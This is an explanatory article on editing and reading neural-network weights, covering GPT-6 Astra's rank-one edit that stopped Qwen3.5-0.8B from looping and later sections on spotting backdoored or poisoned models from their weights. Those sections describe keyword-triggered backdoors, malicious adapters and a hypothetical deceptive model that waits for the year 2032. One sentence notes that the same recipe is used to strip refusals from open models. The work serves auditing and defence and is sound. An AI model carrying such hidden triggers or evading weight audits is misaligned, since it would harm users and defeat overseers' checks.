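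In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) tested Astra on a larger benchmark of 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra could use Python and run a network up to 50 times per problem. It solved 83% of the problems, including all 448 in which the weights alone determine the answer, such as finding the largest output a network can produce. It solved 69% of those in which the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that Astra had not seen. Of its 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights.

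The researchers kept adjusting the difficulty to find where Astra began to fail, so the 83% is not a general success rate. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on 30 problems from the ten tasks where Astra had done worst.

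## A small weight edit that stopped a language model from looping

Astra's best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba with about 800 million weights. In its thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, the model often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its token limit. Alibaba warns about these loops in its description of the model. Takehi and colleagues tested the model in this mode on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 93% of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens.

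Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make the model better at maths without training it or computing gradients. Astra could analyse the weights with Python and run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems or other texts. Wang and colleagues point out that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not say how to fix it.

### From looping answers to a direction

Astra first inspected the model's answers to practice problems and confirmed that looping was the main fault. It then wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a passage of productive reasoning with a looping version of the same reasoning. Astra ran all eight texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token. It subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "loop direction", u. Much the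 same method produced the cheese vector in the maze network.

Using Astra's published logs, Barry (2026) found in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* that this step took 15 minutes. Astra then spent about eight hours deciding which weights to change and by how much.

It chose to edit the matrices through which the neurons in layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. Each matrix has 3,584 columns, one per neuron. A neuron's column, w, is the vector of 1,024 numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activation. The dot product u · w measures how far that vector points along the loop direction. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple of this part:

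new w = w − α × (u · w) × u

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, u is (0.6, 0.8) and a neuron's column w is (2, 1). Then u · w = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. With α = 1, the new column is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u. With α = 6, the new column is (−5.2, −8.6), whose component along u is −10, so the neuron now pushes away from looping five times as strongly as it originally pushed towards it.

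Astra tried several versions, each on a fresh batch of practice problems, so small differences between them may be chance.

| Columns edited in each of the two layers | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | About 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

When Astra used a random direction instead of u, accuracy was only 12.5%. The last version in the table became the final edit. In each of two layers, it changed the 64 columns that wrote most strongly along u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the whole attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during a service outage.

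### Why the weight edit is also activation steering

Every edited column changes by some multiple of the same vector, u. We can therefore write the whole change to one matrix as a single column of numbers, u, times a single row, v. The entry of v for an edited neuron is −α × (u · w), and the entry for every other neuron is zero. If W is the original matrix and h is the list of neuron activations, the edited layer computes

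(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v · h)u

The first term is the original output, and the second is u multiplied by the dot product v · h. In the example, the neuron's entry in v is −6 × 2 = −12. If its activation is 0.5, the edit adds −6u, or (−3.6, −4.8). If its activation is 2, the edit adds −24u, and if the neuron is inactive, it adds nothing.

Wang and colleagues describe Astra's edit as a special case of activation steering, in which the direction is fixed and the strength depends linearly on the current activations. Editing the weights and steering the activations in this way give exactly the same outputs, but the weight edit needs no extra code when the model runs. The edit also has the form of a rank-one adapter, with v as the read vector and u as the write vector, although Astra built it without gradient training.

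The read vector makes the steering selective by setting the strength of the push at each token. TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, an interactive demonstration, shows recorded answers in which the push was about two to four times as large inside loops as in the rest of the same answer. The recordings cover only four loops and one control, but they fit the aim of pushing harder when the model repeats itself. Wang and colleagues improved the edit further by keeping Astra's direction and training the read vector.

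They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than the model's real answers, possibly because the two texts in each invented pair differ in little except repetition. In real answers, looping passages tend to come later than non-looping ones and may concern different problems, so the averages can differ for reasons besides repetition.

### Effects of the repair

The edited model did better on all three tests that Takehi and colleagues report, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

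| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% | +40.2 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% | +53.3 |
| Accuracy on IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% | +41.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% | −59.9 |

Other researchers have reproduced the main result. Barry measured 50.9% for the edited model on MATH-500, and Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, measured 52.1%. The IFEval result supports Astra's diagnosis because Astra tuned the edit on maths problems. If the edit had only taught the model something about maths, we would not expect it to triple the model's score on following instructions, whereas stopping loops should help on any task where the model loops.

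### An obstacle removed

Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit lets the model finish answers it could already work out. The original score of 7.9% says very little about the model's mathematical ability, since only 7% of its answers ended before the limit. (The scoring must have accepted a few answers that ran to the limit, or the score could not have exceeded 7%.)

The clearest evidence comes from switching the thinking mode off, which is the model's default setting. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports a replication in which Jonathan Coletti tested both models on MATH-500 with thinking on and off.

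| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited | 50.2% | 43.6% |

With thinking on, the edit raised accuracy by 42.8 percentage points. With thinking off, it lowered accuracy by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3). It also lowered scores on GSM8K by 1.4 points and on IFEval by 1.7. If the edit had added mathematical skill, accuracy should have risen at least somewhat in both modes.

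Astra's less successful runs support the same conclusion. When Takehi and colleagues gave it 10 batches instead of 50, the resulting model still hit the limit on 87.2% of answers and scored 12.3% on MATH-500. With 25 batches, the figures were 86.4% and 14.1%.

They also asked Astra to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Astra's best edit raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7%, a gain Astra reported as "not established". Only 8.5% of the original model's answers hit the limit, so stopping loops could recover few answers. This is a reasonable check on the explanation, but Gemma is also a much smaller model, and the lack of an established gain doesn't rule out a weight edit that would make it better at maths.

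Training experiments on other models suggest that small changes can bring out skills a model already has. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training only vectors added at each layer, with the original weights unchanged, matched and sometimes exceeded full fine-tuning on maths tests with four base models.

#### How the gain depends on the settings

Takehi and colleagues chose conditions in which the model loops badly. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to 0.6. The developer recommends 1.0 for general use of the thinking mode, and a limit of 81,920 tokens for competition maths. Takehi and colleagues defend their conditions as a reasonable setting in which looping occurs, and argue that turning thinking off avoids the looping without repairing the weights.

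The edit repairs the thinking mode under those settings, but a sixfold gain overstates what a user would get. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, ran the original model with thinking off and the developer's other recommended settings. The model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how he counted answers. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) cautions that this result is not directly comparable with the edited model's, because several settings differ.

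Scores also depend on the token limit. Toledo's score fell to 30.0% with a limit of 8,000 tokens. Syed found that Astra's edited model finished with a correct answer on 6.7% of problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens and on 52.1% with a limit of 32,768. Even without endless loops, the edited model needs a lot of text to reach an answer.

### Replacing the search with a linear program

Once u is fixed, the remaining task is to choose v, which says which neurons to edit and how strongly. Barry noticed that this is close to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The push on a token is v · h, so the requirements for a good edit are simple inequalities:

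- on looping tokens, v · h must be at most −δ, so that the edit pushes away from looping by at least δ
- on productive tokens, v · h must lie between −ε and ε, so that the edit does very little

Among the vectors that meet these conditions, the program picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This tends to make most entries exactly zero, so the program chooses the neurons and the strengths together.

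Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 1) on a looping token and (0.1, 1) on a productive one. We require a push of at least 1 away from looping on the first token and allow at most 0.1 in either direction on the second. Editing only the second neuron, with v = (0, −1), pushes both tokens by −1, which exceeds the limit on the productive one. The program instead returns v = (−0.5, 0), which pushes the looping token by −1 and the productive one by −0.05. The second neuron is left unedited because it is equally active on both tokens.

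Barry took the tokens from the model's own answers. No v met every condition in the real model, so his program penalised violations instead of forbidding them. He kept the eight most influential neurons in each layer and solved the problem again for those alone. Each solution took about a minute. He tried Astra's loop direction and one he computed automatically from the model's answers with a simple repetition detector.

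| Version | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

(Astra's edit covers 131,072 positions, but 884 of the stored values stayed the same, perhaps because the changes were too small for the file's number format.)

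With Astra's direction, the linear program did about as well while changing an eighth as many weights. Someone who already knew which layers to edit could therefore have skipped most of Astra's eight-hour search. Barry took the two layers from Astra in both versions, so his results don't show that the program could have found the repair from scratch.

Ordinary training is also a strong alternative. Syed fine-tuned the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients, and 50 of the model's own correct answers were enough training data. After two to nine minutes on one graphics processor, accuracy with a limit of 4,096 tokens rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Changing 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%. At the full limit of 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit still reached higher accuracy (52.1%) than Syed's full-strength edits (about 45.7%).

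### What a successful edit proves about understanding

Pushing against u reduced looping, while pushing along a random direction had almost no effect, which is evidence that u plays a causal role in looping. The repair is weaker evidence that the edited neurons cause the loops. If they did, removing their contribution along u should have been enough, but removing it from every column in both layers brought accuracy only to 33%. Pushing in the opposite direction worked much better, so the final edit probably partly offsets repetition that arises elsewhere in the model.

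Syed's edits are also in a different place, concentrated on one nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. Changing the weights from those channels adds almost the same vector to the residual stream for every token, so the edits act much like fixed vectors. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of such an edit. Combining Astra's edit with one of Syed's at half strength raised MATH-500 accuracy to 62.2% and halved the number of tokens used. At least two quite different changes can therefore reduce the fault, and neither shows that it has a single origin.

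Calling u the "loop direction" may also overstate what we know about it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Two vectors that each steered well for one task could produce a third, unrelated behaviour when added together. So a direction that works at one strength may not correspond to a concept the network uses. Astra chose the strength by testing, so success at α = 6 doesn't establish what u represents in normal operation.

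Astra also had feedback that a reader of raw weights would lack, because it measured activations, tried edits and kept what worked. Its failures with 10 and 25 batches suggest that this feedback was important, although Maier notes that each budget had only one run. Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have used the same recipe, which people already use to remove refusals from open models.

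To show that it understood the mechanism, Astra would have to make predictions before running the edited model. For example, it could try to predict which problems would still make the model loop, since a third of the edited model's answers still hit the limit.

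## Looking for hidden behaviour in weights without running the model

Astra could diagnose the looping because it appeared in almost every answer. An auditor may instead face a model that behaves well until a rare trigger appears, such as a particular phrase in the prompt. A planted behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor.

Suppose one prompt in a million triggers a hidden behaviour. An auditor who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a service that answers a billion prompts would produce it about 1,000 times. An attacker who knows the trigger can cause the behaviour at will. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and points out that rare failures can become much more common when conditions change. The weights that produce the behaviour are there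 before it is triggered, so reading them might reveal it earlier.

### Picking out the poisoned model

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could do this with language models. They gave it the weights of two models as plain text, told it that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could read and write files but couldn't run code. Both models used the Olmo 3 design with 190 million weights. The poisoned one wrote gibberish whenever the keyword SUDO appeared in angle brackets.

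In other tests, Astra was given the base model Qwen3.5-0.8B and two adapters, and had to pick the bad adapter. The last column shows how often random guessing would do at least as well.

| What Astra had to find | Correct | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 1% |
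| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 43% |

For the second row, ten random guesses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 120 have exactly seven right answers, 45 have eight, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. Random guessing would therefore get at least seven right 17% of the time (176 of 1,024), so this result is weak evidence that Astra could tell the models apart.

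#### The traces that gave the first model away

The perfect score came from a side effect of the attack. A language model's vocabulary includes special tokens that rarely occur in normal text. The input weights for a few of these tokens still looked freshly initialised in the clean model but had changed in the poisoned one. Astra cited this change in every run and concluded that the special tokens were the trigger.

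The gibberish is the more likely cause. The researchers drew it from the whole vocabulary, including the special tokens, so the poisoned model was trained on tokens that rarely appeared in the clean model's training. Training leaves the weights of unused inputs near their starting values, as it did in the game-playing networks. Gibberish made only of ordinary words would probably not have left this trace. The trace was also easy to spot, since the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B picked the right model in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. All the runs used the same poisoned model, so they show that Astra spots this model reliably, but they don't show that it would spot another.

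The model poisoned afterwards was made by training the clean model a little more, which slightly changed all the weights. Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text, and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

#### Only four adapters

The 1% figure also overstates the strength of the evidence from the 23 correct answers on malicious personas, because it was calculated as if the 32 guesses were independent. There were only two harmless adapters (one explained everything as if to a child, the other was gloomy and reluctant to help) and two malicious ones (one always lied, the other ran a scam), so there were only four possible pairs of a harmless and a malicious adapter.

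Astra's score of 72% could have come from a rule unrelated to malice, such as ranking the four adapters by some irrelevant property and always picking the higher one. The two malicious adapters could occupy six equally likely combinations of places in that ranking, and in two of them the rule would get at least three of the four comparisons right, so it would score about 75% or better a third of the time. Astra's explanations fit this possibility, since they focused on which layers an adapter changed most. A convincing test would need many more adapters.

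The backdoored adapters inserted malicious links or refused all requests once a keyword appeared. Astra did no better than chance on them, and it did not identify the keyword or the behaviour in any of the 64 runs. It also never correctly described a trigger or a malicious behaviour in the other tests. Astra was told that one of two files was bad, a hint that a real auditor would not have.

Running code or the model might help. Ahmed notes that in Takehi and colleagues' original experiments, Astra could not identify which of two language models was sycophantic from the weights alone, but could once it was allowed to inspect their attention patterns.

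### Training a model to describe its own changes

Astra had no special training for this work. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning to train models specifically to report what fine-tuning had changed in them.

They made 4,760 small weight differences, each a rank-one adapter that made a model bring up one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret three-digit code. They then trained a single interpretation adapter on 4,660 of these. In each training example, they applied a weight difference and the interpretation adapter to the model together, asked "What topic were you trained on?", and adjusted only the interpretation adapter to make the right answer more likely. The method still runs the model but doesn't need the secret code.

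Another language model graded Qwen3-4B's answers on the 100 weight differences held back for testing, and they averaged 4.76 on a five-point scale. A questioner who asked the altered model 20 ordinary questions and then guessed the topic scored 1.38. The interpretation adapter still scored 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the prompt, a kind of trigger that did not appear in its training. It also worked on adapters of higher rank, but less well on weight differences from full fine-tuning of the same model.

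Goel and colleagues trained a second interpretation adapter on 8,760 weight differences from a different task. Each difference came from training the model on 100 invented news stories about one event, and the adapter had to supply the headline. The table shows how each interpretation adapter performed on both tasks.

| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
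| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the altered model directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was almost useless outside its own task, so an auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect could not rely on either. Every example in the first task also had exactly one hidden topic, so the adapter learned to name a topic but not to judge whether anything was hidden.

The researchers then trained adapters to report the secret three-digit code instead of the topic, and these got 0 of 100 right in each of five models. Random guessing would average 0.5 correct answers in 500 attempts, so the adapters may have learned nothing about the codes. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger is harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. An auditor who knew the format could try all 1,000 codes, and knowing the hidden topic would help them recognise the right one,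 but real triggers may not have a known format.

The method also needs the model from before fine-tuning, so it cannot help find a backdoor that was there from the start of training, like the one in Goworek and colleagues' first model.

### Training a reader on harmless faults

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to examine a whole network without comparing it to an earlier version. The language model, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, receives each row of the network's weights as if it were a word, followed by a question such as "Does this model have dead neurons?"

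An auditor can't collect examples of every future attack, so Kabra and colleagues trained the reader on about 4,400 small transformers with no backdoors. Many had deliberate but harmless faults, such as disabled neurons, added noise or exaggerated attention weights. The fault most like a backdoor was a shortcut in which one token, anywhere in the input, pushed the network's output towards a particular class. To test a new network, the team asked the reader 13 questions and combined the answers into a suspicion score.

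The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The reader reached 0.93 on a standard backdoor, in which a trigger token in the first position forces a chosen answer, and 0.81 on a mixture of four attacks. The table compares the reader on that mixture with the better of two hand-made weight statistics.

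| Backdoor | Trained reader | Weight statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| The same, trained to evade weight statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| The same, but much fainter | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The statistic measures the part of attention that carries information between positions. It did slightly better than the reader on the standard attack, but failed on a trigger in the last position, because such a trigger hardly uses that route. The reader was more consistent, but it isn't clear that this required a language model, because Kabra and colleagues did not compare the reader with a smaller detector trained on the same harmless faults.

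The reader flagged 20% of clean networks at the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors. If 100 of 10,000 networks had backdoors, it would flag 94 of those and 1,980 clean ones, so more than 95% of its warnings would be false. It might still be useful for choosing which networks to examine more closely.

The backdoor reader probably doesn't work out what a network computes. Kabra and colleagues had first trained a model to simulate small transformers from their weights. It predicted their outputs with 99% accuracy when ordinary code combined its intermediate results. When it had to simulate even one block of a network in a single pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could reach by ignoring the block's weights. Starting the backdoor reader from this simulator raised its score on the standard attack to 0.97, but lowered its score on the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73 and its score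 on the faint backdoor to chance. Training to calculate a network's output evidently did not help much with recognising the statistical traces that most of these backdoors leave.

Each network in this study had about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that maps tokens to vectors. The Olmo models that Astra examined are almost 100,000 times larger.

### What a guarantee would need

Kabra and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Draguns and colleagues that no efficient method can set off certain planted behaviours, even with access to the weights. A search that finds nothing therefore can't guarantee that a model is safe, even if methods for reading weights improve. A guarantee would require a proof about how the model behaves on every input it might receive.

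Running every possible input is enough to prove how a tiny network behaves. For example, a network that picks the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Larger models have far too many possible inputs for that, so a proof needs a shortcut.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues looked for ways to guarantee a network's accuracy without running it on every input, using one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a checking program takes the weights and a proposed explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. For example, if the explanation is that larger numbers attract more attention, the program can compare the 64 × 64 pairs of numbers instead of running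 every list. A poor explanation leads to a weak guarantee or a long calculation, so the strength of the guarantee and the length of the calculation together measure how good the explanation is.

More understanding led to shorter proofs, but the researchers could not shorten the part about what attention copies forward. The main obstacle was small effects that the explanation did not cover. Suppose there are 400 such effects, and each can change the right answer's score by 0.05 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they typically add up to about 1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, which gives 20. If the right answer normally leads by 5, the network is almost always correct, but the proof cannot show it.

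A proof that a model is right on at least 99.9% of inputs does not rule out a backdoor whose trigger occurs once in a million inputs. To rule it out, someone would have to define the forbidden behaviour precisely, then prove that no input causes it or that inputs causing it are extremely rare. Nobody has written such a definition for most of what people want from language models.

### Estimating rare behaviour without sampling

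Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates that assume leftover effects are typical. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is pursuing this idea. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the goal as estimating the probability of a catastrophic failure from the learned algorithm and a description of its inputs, without needing any example of the failure. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate.

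One ReLU unit shows how an average can come from weights alone. Suppose it has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. Their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit's average output is then

5 / √(2π) ≈ 1.99

Running the unit on 100 random inputs would typically give an estimate off by about 0.3, and halving that error would take four times as many inputs.

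In later layers, the sums no longer follow an exact bell curve, and the units depend on one another. The Alignment Research Center's method passes the averages, the way units vary together and measures of skew from each layer to the next, with small errors at each layer. Its paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports that the method gives more accurate estimates than sampling for wide networks with random weights.

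The method breaks down as networks get deeper, so the Alignment Research Center launched a public contest in 2026 to improve it. According to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed amount of computation. They may use any method, including sampling.

Whether sampling or calculating from the weights works better depends heavily on the shape of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make weight-based methods more competitive. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth, found that calculating from the weights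 beat sampling on these networks by a factor of about 200 on the contest's score, which multiplies the squared error by the share of the computation budget used.

The Center conjectures that for any computation with random inputs, some method based on the computation's structure can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling. Its researchers had hoped for a stronger result, that such a method can always do better. After n samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over all n is infinite. The stronger conjecture required an estimator for which this sum is finite. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found such estimators for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a version of the general claim. They think the main form of the stronger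 conjecture is very likely false. The weaker conjecture is still open, and they consider the counterexample only slight evidence against it.

Even a proof of the weaker conjecture would leave the hardest steps undone, because it concerns random networks, which have learned nothing and so have no planted behaviour to find. The Center hopes to adapt its estimates to each step of training, but says that good estimates are difficult even for tiny trained networks. The estimates also depend on how the inputs are described. If the description covers only today's prompts, a model whose hidden behaviour is triggered by the year 2032 could receive a very low estimated probability of failure and still fail in that year.
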